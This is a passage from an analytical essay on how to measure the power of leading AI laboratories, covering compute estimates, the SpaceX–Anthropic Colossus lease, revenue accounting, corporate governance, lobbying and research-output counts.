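Measuring how much compute each laboratory uses requires other evidence, because laboratories rarely disclose which chips they have. OpenAI has come closest, as the only frontier developer to have published its total capacity over time, measured in electrical power. It reported 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025.

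A simplified conversion to H100-equivalents needs three facts from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026): the power each chip requires, its speed, and the mix of chips. A server draws 1,275 watts for each H100 it contains, and networking and other equipment add about 14 percent, for a total of 1,453 watts. The total for the newer GB200 is 2,090 watts. Based on its speed, a GB200 counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents. OpenAI had about 1.48 chips of the H100's generation for every chip of the GB200's generation.

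A group of 1.48 H100s and one GB200 therefore draws 1.48 × 1,453 + 2,090 watts, or about 4,240 watts, and supplies 1.48 + 2.53 = 4.01 H100-equivalents. That works out at about 945 per megawatt, so

1,900 megawatts × 945 ≈ 1.8 million H100-equivalents

Epoch AI's full model gives a median of 1.74 million, with a 90 percent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The model includes some older chips that do less work per watt, and it allows for rounding and error in the 1.9 figure.

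Most of the width of that range comes from uncertainty about which chips OpenAI used and what its 1.9 gigawatt figure covered. That much power would have run 1.3 million H100-equivalents if every chip had been an H100, or 2.3 million if every chip had been a GB200. OpenAI also didn't specify whether the figure covered only the computing equipment or the whole building, including cooling. Epoch AI considers it 90 percent likely that the figure covered only the computing equipment. If it covered the whole building, the power available to the chips would be lower by a factor of between 1.1 and 1.7.

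As a check, the researchers made a separate estimate from OpenAI's reported spending of $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025 and the hourly price of chips. It gave 1.64 million, which is very close. (For the end of 2024 the two methods gave 384,000 and 506,000, so the close match for 2025 may owe something to luck.)

### Who used the most in December 2025

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for the five laboratories, covering research, training and serving customers:

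| Laboratory | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The documentation lists a slightly higher figure for SpaceXAI, 635,000, with an interval from 587,000 to 787,000. SpaceXAI was behind OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic on either figure, because its interval ends below where theirs begin. It was probably behind Meta's laboratory too.

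Much of the order among OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic is uncertain. OpenAI's lead over DeepMind is small compared with the uncertainty in either estimate. DeepMind could also have been behind Anthropic or Meta, and Meta could have been ahead of Anthropic. The intervals for OpenAI and Anthropic overlap too, but Epoch AI is confident that OpenAI was ahead, partly because OpenAI had raised about 50 percent more money by then. The order can be clear even when intervals overlap, because an error in an assumption that both estimates share would move both in the same direction and leave their order unchanged.

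DeepMind's interval is the widest because Google does not publish DeepMind's share of its compute. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned 4.98 million H100-equivalents and that about 69 percent of them, or 3.42 million, were installed and running. Google's finance chief has said that around half of its AI compute goes to the cloud business. The researchers guess that DeepMind's models take up 35 percent of the cloud half, through business customers who use Gemini, and 57 percent of the other half. These average to 46 percent, or 1.58 million H100-equivalents. If the guesses were 20 and 40 percent, the estimate would be just over 1 million.

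The estimate for Anthropic rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. As a competitor seeking money, OpenAI had reasons to misstate that number. Anthropic's reported spending on cloud computing was only 42 percent of OpenAI's in 2025. Part of the gap between the spending and capacity ratios may come from Anthropic's cheaper chips or from growth late in the year. Epoch AI gives the power figure a wide margin for error.

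These uncertainties are large enough to change the result of the voting example. If DeepMind's true figure were at the bottom of its interval and the other four were at their medians, OpenAI and Anthropic would be the only pair with a majority. DeepMind's voting power would fall from 28.6 to 14.3 percent, and Anthropic's would rise from 14.3 to 28.6 percent.

### Why the five probably used less than half

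Chip vendors had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but some were still in transit or waiting for installation. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI together used about 3.5 million, which is 22 percent of the larger estimate and 30 percent of the smaller.

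Google and Meta together owned about a third of the world's AI compute, and their laboratories each used perhaps half of the parent company's chips. This adds roughly 15 percentage points to the five laboratories' combined share, bringing it to between 37 and 45 percent. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and counting those chips could add up to 5 points more. It is therefore likely, but not certain, that the five laboratories used less than half of the world's AI compute.

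The rest of the world's AI compute includes chips that run the large recommendation systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see on Facebook and Instagram. Other chips serve smaller developers, run open-weight models, generate video or work on problems in biology and robotics. An agreement among the five laboratories would not cover most of the world's AI compute. Whether that matters depends on how quickly the owners could switch those chips to frontier training, which total compute doesn't measure.

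These figures are a year old, and the industry's capacity grows several times over each year. No matching estimates exist for the end of 2026, but several developments point to changes in the ranking. In testimony, Greg Brockman, who is OpenAI's president, put its compute bill for 2026 at $50 billion, about three times what it spent in 2025. Anthropic is growing at least as fast. It spent $6.8 billion on compute in all of 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 alone, it spent $5.6 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*, which relays a Fortune report. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, which would close most of the gap between them.

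Epoch AI finds that the capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the two companies have kept growing faster than that, the five laboratories' combined share has probably risen and may now be above half.

SpaceX had about 1.7 gigawatts in place by the end of September, according to *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng). That was close to OpenAI's total nine months earlier, but SpaceX was by then renting out capacity, and its own laboratory could use only part of it.

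### The Colossus lease

Colossus 1 is a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. xAI built it to train its Grok models. In May 2026 Anthropic rented all of it, and soon afterwards it also rented part of the newer Colossus 2. An Epoch AI table of record-setting data centres now lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user, in the row for September 2024. Anthropic did not rent it until twenty months later, so anyone who took that row literally would conclude that Anthropic was using the world's largest data centre when a competitor was actually using it.

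Anthropic needed the chips because demand for its coding product had exceeded its capacity, causing frequent outages. One of its founders, Tom Brown, visited xAI's offices in late March to negotiate, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Hindustan Times ran as *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also asked Meta for compute, and Meta considered the request but declined for the time being. Refusing access is the most direct power an owner has, but Anthropic found another supplier. Meta's refusal may have delayed Anthropic or raised its expenses without changing what it built.

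SpaceX had its own reasons to rent out Colossus 1. Musk said that SpaceXAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a less flattering account from Bloomberg, in which delays and mismatched chips had made it difficult to connect Colossus 1 to SpaceX's other data centres. If that account is right, SpaceXAI's compute in the December table included a large facility that it struggled to combine with its other data centres.

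Anthropic originally agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, and the two companies then enlarged the deal. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the terms in the companies' filings to the American securities regulator. By October Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion over terms that extend into 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything. Neither company can cancel before January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under another. After that, either can leave on 90 days' notice.

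At $3.1 billion a month, the SpaceX lease alone would cost more than Anthropic's entire compute bill in the second quarter of 2026, which averaged $1.9 billion a month. (Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic is paying a premium, so its share of the chips may be smaller than its share of the cost.)

### What an owner can make a tenant do

Musk has claimed a say over safety. After the deal, he wrote on X that SpaceX would provide compute to companies "taking the right steps" to ensure that their AI is good for humanity, and that it reserved the right to take the compute back if their AI did harm. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, pointed out that Musk would presumably decide what counts as harm. The formal press release did not include the condition (Fortune, 2026). The terms the two companies have described in their filings concern price, capacity, duration and notice. SpaceX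 told the regulator that it did not have to file the contracts themselves, so outsiders can't check whether they contain anything like Musk's condition.

Its absence might make little difference from spring 2027, when SpaceX will be free to end the lease for any reason. The threat of ending it is real, but it is a clumsy way to influence safety. SpaceX could penalize Anthropic for refusing to adopt a safeguard or stop a particular use, but it could not impose either change itself. 90 days is also a long time to wait if a dangerous model is already in use. Anthropic would keep the model's parameters throughout and could keep running the model on chips from Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

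Carrying out the threat would also hurt SpaceX. One client, which SpaceX calls Customer B and Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5 percent of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. SpaceX has told the regulator that it could easily find other customers, and this is believable because compute is scarce.

Musk's remarks suggest a more ordinary reason for ending the lease, which is that SpaceX may want the compute itself. In May he said that SpaceX "might need it back" if compute became very tight, according to Telegraph India's *Elon Musk says SpaceX signed six-month Colossus AI lease agreement with Anthropic*. In November, after reports that Anthropic might stop renting in mid-2027, he replied that SpaceX would be happy to have the capacity back, though he expected the opposite.

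Musk also says he agreed to the lease only after spending time with Anthropic's senior staff and being impressed by their efforts on safety. If so, safety was a condition of the deal from the start. But SpaceX's AI business had just lost about $2.5 billion in a quarter and had a data centre that its own laboratory no longer needed for training, so it would probably have leased the building to somebody anyway. Anthropic's safety work was also well under way before Musk asked about it. In Dahl's terms, SpaceX's influence on that work, M, was probably close to zero when the two companies signed.

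Anthropic's contracts with the large cloud companies are hard to leave. According to a confidential prospectus that Reuters saw in September, reported in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, Anthropic planned to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure over a decade. For about 80 percent of that, it either could not cancel or would have to pay regardless of use. The commitments included $111.1 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon. If Anthropic uses less than it promised, it must pay the difference.

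The published terms give Google and Amazon no say over safeguards, but they affect Anthropic's decision about whether to train. A developer that must pay for its chips whether or not it uses them loses more by pausing than one that can return them. The contracts therefore put pressure on Anthropic to keep training, even if nobody at Google or Amazon wants or asks for that.

Anthropic evidently thinks its suppliers could use their position against it. It warned investors that its compute could be "curtailed, repriced, or terminated". Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, supply it, resell its models and compete with it. They can also see its prices, and this could influence how much compute they let it have. Anthropic has begun to lease chips directly and place them in data centres that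 other companies operate, partly to depend less on these suppliers. However, its warnings concern money and access, and give no example of a supplier asking it to change how it trains or tests a model.

An owner has more direct control when it runs the model itself. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models from its own data centres, using chips that might amount to another quarter of OpenAI's fleet. Microsoft decides how many of those chips serve customers, and OpenAI can't move them to research. Epoch AI leaves them out of OpenAI's total for 2025 but includes the equivalent chips in Anthropic's, because Anthropic pays for them and records all the revenue. It treats these similar arrangements differently mainly because of the companies' accounting.

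Google, the largest owner of AI compute, both rents out chips and rents them from others. It rents TPUs to Anthropic, but it also wanted more compute than it had, and in October 2026 it was due to start renting 110,000 chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month.

### Research, training and serving customers

The decisions that a laboratory's compute affects depend on how the laboratory divides it. Compute for experiments affects how soon a developer discovers a dangerous capability or a way to make it safer. Compute for the main training run determines whether and when a particular system can be built. Compute for serving customers limits how many people can use a finished model, and if the model runs only on its developer's chips, switching them off makes it unavailable.

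In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve customers and half for research and training. In 2024, research and training took the larger share, and most of that went to experiments rather than final training runs. A regulator who inspected only the final runs would have missed most of the compute used to develop new models.

More recent figures from Anthropic's public filing show that it spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. At least $5.93 billion (66 percent) went on training, research and internal use, at most $2.38 billion (27 percent) on serving paying customers, and no more than $640 million on free access. Comparing Anthropic's total compute with OpenAI's would miss the difference in how they use it. If the two companies' proportions in these periods are typical,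 Anthropic could match OpenAI's research and training compute with about three-quarters of OpenAI's total.

The categories are not fixed, however. Anthropic describes its compute as a single resource that all its work shares, and it does not disclose how it decides the split. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reported that when Anthropic announced the Colossus lease, it planned to use the chips mainly to serve Claude subscribers. Losing those chips could still reduce training and research. Suppose Anthropic had lost a quarter of its compute in the first half of 2026 and had kept serving every customer, including free users. Measured in dollars, its compute for training and research would have fallen 38 percent, from $5.9 billion to $3.7 billion. A supplier could force Anthropic to cut back by withdrawing chips, but Anthropic would decide which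 uses to cut.

None of these figures separates safety research from work on capabilities. Both fall under research and training, so two laboratories with the same totals could be using very different amounts of compute for safety research.

### Who decides inside Google

A company's total compute also doesn't show disagreements among its own people over how to use it. In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, a leading AI researcher who had left to start a company, and he went to work on Gemini. Less than two years later, according to the Wall Street Journal's story in the Hindustan Times, he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project. He left for OpenAI shortly afterwards.

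Google has a formal process for dividing its compute, but people familiar with the matter told the Journal that co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrides it and moves capacity to projects he considers important. An outsider who read the official allocation might credit a committee with Brin's choice. Dahl illustrated this kind of mistake with his corporation president.

These accounts are anonymous and describe a bitter dispute, and people who lost compute have reasons to complain about how Google distributed it. But the accounts are consistent with Epoch AI's difficulty in estimating DeepMind's share, since even an accurate figure for one month might be out of date after Brin's next intervention. Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind until August 2026, was reportedly frustrated that long-term research received too little compute, even though DeepMind was one of the two laboratories with the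 most compute in the world and Google owned a quarter of all AI chips by capacity.

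## Counting revenue and testing whether money becomes political influence

Anthropic used less compute than OpenAI in December 2025, but by the following summer it was taking in much more revenue. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue run rate at $9 billion at the end of 2025 and, based on press reports, at $65 billion by the end of July 2026. OpenAI began 2026 at about $20 billion, according to Mint's *OpenAI’s revenue run rate is $20 billion lower than reported*, and had passed $40 billion by August. Later figures come from the filings for Anthropic's initial public offering in November and from numbers OpenAI gave its investors.

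| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's run rate | OpenAI's run rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start of the year | $9 billion | $20 billion |
| Late summer | $65 billion (end of July) | over $40 billion (August) |
| September | $71 billion | about $50 billion |
| End of October | $81 billion | no figure |
| End of November | no figure | about $50 billion |

Anthropic's run-rate revenue rose by $10 billion to $81 billion in the autumn, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. OpenAI's run rate stayed at about $50 billion from September to November, and its revenue for the quarter was running nearly 20 percent below its own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

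Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate of $9 billion but booked $4.59 billion in revenue for the year, as Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports from the filing. In autumn 2026, its run rate was $81 billion, while its revenue for the twelve months to the end of September was about $35 billion.

Run rates are easy to get wrong. In late September several outlets put OpenAI's run rate at nearly $70 billion, which Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, corrected to $50 billion. Mint, relaying the Financial Times, attributes the error mainly to an attempt to make OpenAI's figure comparable with Anthropic's. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* gives another explanation, that investors heard revenue had grown by 70 percent and applied this to the $40 billion they already had for August, which gives $68 billion.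 The growth may well have been measured from an earlier, lower month. Run rates of $30 billion in July, $40 billion in August and $50 billion in September would produce the $10 billion that OpenAI took in over the quarter.

Quarterly revenue is safer to compare. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* reports third-quarter revenue of $10 billion for OpenAI and about $17 billion for Anthropic, but the two companies don't include the same things in revenue.

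### The same sale, booked two ways

Many businesses buy AI models through an account they already have with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to the AI developer. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $30, Anthropic books $100 of revenue and $30 of costs. According to You and Bye, OpenAI books only the cut it receives from the cloud provider.

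Sales through cloud platforms made up 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Anthropic's fees to these and other sales partners rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier, so they totaled at least that much. Subtracting them from its half-year revenue of $16.3 billion leaves at most $13.6 billion. OpenAI took in $12.4 billion over the same six months, based on the sum of the quarterly figures in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public*. Subtracting the fees therefore reduces Anthropic's lead over OpenAI from 31 percent to 10 percent or less.

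Even that is probably too generous to Anthropic. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own chips, so OpenAI gets its cut without paying for the computing, whereas Anthropic pays for the computing behind its platform sales. A stricter comparison would count Anthropic's $8.5 billion in direct sales and replace its platform sales, about $7.8 billion, with the cut it would have earned on OpenAI's terms. To have led OpenAI in the first half of the year, Anthropic would have needed a cut of at least 50 percent. In the third quarter, about 15 percent would have been enough if platforms still brought in 48 percent of its revenue. Anthropic's third-quarter lead therefore looks fairly solid, but its first-half lead depends on how platform sales are counted.

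The larger figure also does not show who controls the relationship with the customer. Anthropic warns in its filing that the cloud companies could favour their own models over Claude. Some of the revenue that counts towards Anthropic's size might therefore depend on decisions by a company such as Amazon.

These rankings omit Google DeepMind, which used about as much compute as OpenAI in December 2025, because You and Bye compare only companies whose main business is selling models. Google's business is mostly advertising and cloud services. Anthropic and OpenAI had a combined revenue run rate of about $105 billion by August, in a generative AI market that the research firm Exponential View estimated at $175 billion in June. Every other dedicated developer was below $1 billion at last count.

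### From revenue to compute and back

You and Bye describe a feedback loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, the revenue buys more compute, and the compute produces better AI. Investors speed up the loop by advancing money against expected revenue.

According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic earned 40 cents in revenue for each dollar it spent on compute in early 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. The third-quarter figures show a fall to about $1.70.

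Revenue affects compute only after a long delay. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it chose much of the capacity it was using in autumn 2026 back in 2025, when its revenue run rate was still between $1 billion and $9 billion. A company's revenue today may therefore be a better guide to its compute a year from now than to its compute today.

Customers have supplied more of Anthropic's money than one might expect. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the share-listing document, thezvi notes that the company had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. It had spent only about $9 billion of its investors' money, against roughly $21 billion of revenue since the start of 2023. However, its commitments of about $900 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, rest on expected revenue, since no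 supplier would accept them on the strength of $35 billion a year. The share sale and an accompanying private placement raised $107.3 billion, more than six times the third quarter's revenue. Of this, $26 billion came from companies that sell or design chips or run data centres, including Nvidia, Broadcom, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet. Critics call such deals circular because the suppliers get much of the money back as orders.

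OpenAI did not pull away from Anthropic despite its early lead, which suggests that the loop is weaker than it sounds. At the end of 2025 OpenAI had about one and a half times Anthropic's compute and more than twice its revenue run rate, but Anthropic overtook it in quarterly revenue within six months. Epoch AI had projected from earlier trends that the two companies' run rates would cross in August 2026, at about $43 billion, with a 90 percent interval from February 2026 to April 2027. You and Bye suggest that coding agents became good enough to sell on a new scale around the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, late in 2025. A good product at the right time apparently mattered more than a head start in compute and sales. Anthropic's growth later slowed as OpenAI cut prices and released stronger models.

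A revenue lead doesn't last long enough to be much of a guarantee of control over the next system, but it can still affect how a developer thinks about that system. In thezvi's reading of the filing, Anthropic's core plan is to use its AI to build better AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. A developer that believes this will expect to lose a lot by pausing.

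### What the money obliges a developer to do

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasts these commitments with customers who can leave at any time. Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that none accounted for more than 10 percent. No single customer could cripple the company by leaving. But all of them can compare its prices and restrictions with OpenAI's, and Anthropic loses sales if a safeguard blocks too much legitimate work. Large customers may also object to limits on use, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic.

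A rough calculation shows that Anthropic can clearly afford to pause training for a few months now, but its compute contracts will make a pause harder to afford later. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the November share sale and private placement brought its total to around $235 billion, excluding shares that existing investors sold. About $71 billion of its commitments fall due in the twelve months from September. It could pay that three times over with no revenue, though it also has staff and other costs, and customers would keep paying for existing models during a pause. Another $381 billion falls due between then and the end of 2030, or about $117 billion a year, which is well above the October run rate.

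Shareholders can usually insist on growth, but at Anthropic voting power is almost completely separate from economic ownership. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single Class F share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters and no right to profits. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds that share. Strategic partners mostly hold Class N shares, which carry a right to profits but no votes. Amazon has an economic stake of roughly 9 percent and notes that could convert into another 11 percent, subject to a cap that Amazon can waive. Google's economic stake is at least 6.6 percent.

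The Banzhaf index measures a voter's power by how often a winning coalition would lose without that voter. Under simple majority, every winning coalition needs the holder of 50.1 percent of the votes and no one else. The founders' company therefore has all the voting power on ordinary matters in a company that investors valued at about $2 trillion on its first day of trading, and the public shareholders have none. The founders decide by majority among themselves how to cast the 50.1 percent, so any four of them can control it.

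But they don't choose most of the board. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company. According to thezvi, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This gives the directors legal protection if they choose a costly delay, but doesn't require them to choose one.

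Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised at the listing to take as long as necessary over safety and "not bend to either business or political pressure". The company's voting structure makes the promise more believable than it would be at an ordinary company, but investors can still sell their shares, and a lower price would make it harder to raise money for chips. thezvi reads the filing as more guarded than the speech. On this reading, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own, but thinks the whole industry would have to adopt its other proposals for slowing down together.

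OpenAI has no public shareholders yet. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that it would be "ill-advised" to list at that point, citing safety concerns. OpenAI was also behind Anthropic in sales at the time, so it is hard to know how much safety concerns influenced his view.

### Models that people use without paying the developer

Revenue is a particularly poor guide to the influence of developers who publish their models. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Several of those firms release open-weight models, which anyone with enough chips can run without paying the developer.

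Downloads show a very different ranking. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) studied downloads from Hugging Face, the main public library of open-weight models. In the year to August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for about 17 percent of downloads and American companies for just under 16 percent. Much of the rest went to models from individuals and community groups, who often adapt a larger company's model.

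A download count records requests for a model's files on one site, so it misses copies obtained elsewhere. An automated testing system may download the same model hundreds of times, while a company may download it once and serve a million people from that copy. The count also doesn't show whether anyone ran the model, what they did with it, or whether they removed its safeguards first.

Counting the tokens that models process, which are short pieces of text such as words or parts of words, comes closer to measuring actual use. *State of AI* (2025), by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, counts tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can buy access to many different models. Chinese open-weight models rose from about 1 percent of OpenRouter's weekly tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30 percent in some weeks of 2025, and averaged about 13 percent over the year.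 But programmers who use OpenRouter are more likely than most to try a cheap new model, and the count leaves out people who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic or run a model privately.

Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, argues that tokens are a better measure of leadership than revenue, according to Asianet Newsable. He has an obvious interest in saying so, since OpenAI has been cutting its prices and gaining share by volume. But he has a point, because if a developer halves its price and use doubles, its revenue stays the same while its model is used for twice as much work.

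A published model can have a large influence on safety even if few people use it. Epoch AI estimates that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on its measure of cyber ability, is 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models. If a closed developer refuses to let customers use its model to attack computer networks, then by this estimate the refusal keeps that ability out of general circulation for about half a year, until somebody publishes an equally capable model that users can alter. Z.ai and its competitors therefore strongly influence how long a closed developer's safeguards matter, though they earn very little from it.

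Models that a company uses only internally earn nothing directly either, though they may be its most capable systems and the ones that most affect what it builds next. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently been doubling roughly every month, but none of this use counts as sales. Models that a developer withholds also produce no sales. OpenAI cancelled its planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after finding that the model did not meet its safety standards, and that decision would appear in a revenue table only as an absence of income.

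### Access, spending and changes in the law

A wealthy developer can also try to influence the rules by hiring lobbyists, funding candidates and meeting with officials, but it can still fail to change a law.

Lobbying costs very little by the industry's standards. OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed spending about $3 million on US federal lobbying in 2025, the last full year on record. For Anthropic, that was less than a thousandth of its revenue. Meta disclosed about $26 million, though its laboratory probably used less compute than either OpenAI or Anthropic. Some of Meta's spending concerned social media and other matters unrelated to AI models. Revenue is therefore very unlikely to limit a leading developer's lobbying, and a company that doubled its sales would not necessarily lobby more effectively.

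Access is even easier to get, but it can have no effect on policy. In May 2023 Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee and proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models. The senators received him warmly, and one asked whether he would be willing to run it. Congress did not create the agency. Critics suspected that licensing would have protected OpenAI from smaller competitors, so the public may have been better off without it. By Dahl's measure M, the testimony seems to have had little influence, since it barely changed the probability of a licensing law.

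OpenAI may have had more effect on European law, at a time when it had almost no income. In *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) reported for Time that OpenAI sent European officials a paper in September 2022 arguing that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. The European Parliament's text of June 2023 left out earlier wording that would have treated such models as inherently high-risk. OpenAI's revenue in 2022 was $28 million, according to a report cited by You and Bye. But Microsoft and Google had lobbied for much the same thing, and members of the Parliament had their own doubts about the wording, so OpenAI might have got what it wanted without sending the paper.

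The industry's spending on lobbying failed most clearly in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from the budget bill. Large technology companies had lobbied for the ban, and the House of Representatives had included it in the bill. In December, President Trump pursued the same aim by signing an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so the companies had won over the president without getting the ban they wanted from Congress.

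New York is a harder case to judge. Its RAISE Act, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, became law in December 2025 over the industry's objections. During the final negotiations, the governor had the maximum fine cut from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The companies wanted a weaker law, but the governor also wanted the law to resemble California's, which had lower fines, and may have made the change even without industry pressure.

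It is also hard to tell whether election spending changes results. In 2024, campaign funds financed by cryptocurrency companies spent about $40 million against Ohio senator Sherrod Brown, who lost. Donald Trump carried Ohio by 11 points the same day, so Brown might well have lost anyway. Leading the Future, a campaign fund with the same strategy, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments for the 2026 elections. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It chose Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, as its first target a month before the act became law. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group on the other side.

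AI money is on both sides, so total spending is a poor measure of what the industry as a whole can obtain. Win rates are unreliable too. A fund that backs only safe candidates will have an excellent record and no influence on who gets elected, much like Dahl's chameleon in the Senate. It may still gain some gratitude from the winners. A legislator who has watched a colleague face a $10 million campaign may also never propose a bill that would provoke one, which is the kind of influence Bachrach and Baratz described.

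*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande, 2024) is the most direct attempt to find out how AI companies influence policy. It examines regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests at the public's expense. The researchers interviewed 17 AI policy experts about American rules for general-purpose AI, asking which outcomes would amount to capture, which companies were trying to influence policy, and how. The experts worried mostly about having no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals too heavily over others.

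Agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions policymakers consider at all, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Advocacy, which includes lobbying, came up in 13. Ten experts mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of information that regulators need. Seven mentioned the status that companies enjoy among officials, and seven mentioned influence on the media.

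These figures count how many experts mentioned each channel. They don't measure how often companies use it or whether it has changed a law, and the 17 experts, who all follow AI policy for a living, may have read the same news stories. The channels they describe are still plausible, and most of this activity would not appear in lobbying disclosures. Officials often depend on developers to tell them what a new model can do, and a developer has that advantage because it built the model, even if the model hasn't earned any revenue.

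## Counting research output: papers, patents and adopted ideas

Papers and patents leave a public record of the ideas that come from a company or a country. The best-known counts come from the AI Index, an annual report by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) gives these figures for the United States and China:

| Measure | United States | China |
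| --- | --- | --- |
| AI publications, 2024 | 7.3% | 17.8% |
| Citations of AI publications, 2024 | 12.6% | 20.6% |
| AI patents granted, 2024 | 12.1% | 74.2% |
| Citations of AI patents granted from 2010 to 2024 | 51.9% | 29.8% |
| Papers among the 100 most cited, 2024 | 46 | 41 |
| Notable models, 2025 | 50 | 30 |

### Why China leads some counts and the United States others

The index counts English-language papers from OpenAlex, a free database of scholarly work, using a program to pick out those about AI. A country gets one count for every paper with at least one author there. A minor paper counts as much as a famous one, so a country with many researchers who have to publish will do well. Universities wrote 68 percent of the AI papers whose origin is known and companies about 11 percent, but companies produced 92 percent of notable models. The first row of the table therefore mostly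 describes a country's universities, and the last row its companies.

Citations narrow China's lead. Relative to their numbers, American papers received about 50 percent more citations than Chinese ones.

The index could not assign 39 percent of the 2024 papers to any country. The OECD, which uses the same database, knows the authors' institutions for only about 51 percent of AI papers. The missing data probably doesn't threaten China's lead, because the American share of the unassigned papers would have to exceed the Chinese share by 27 percentage points to cancel that lead. But it makes trends hard to trust. The American share of publications fell by three percentage points in the same year that the unassigned share jumped, while the American share of citations barely moved, so some of the apparent decline may be missing data.

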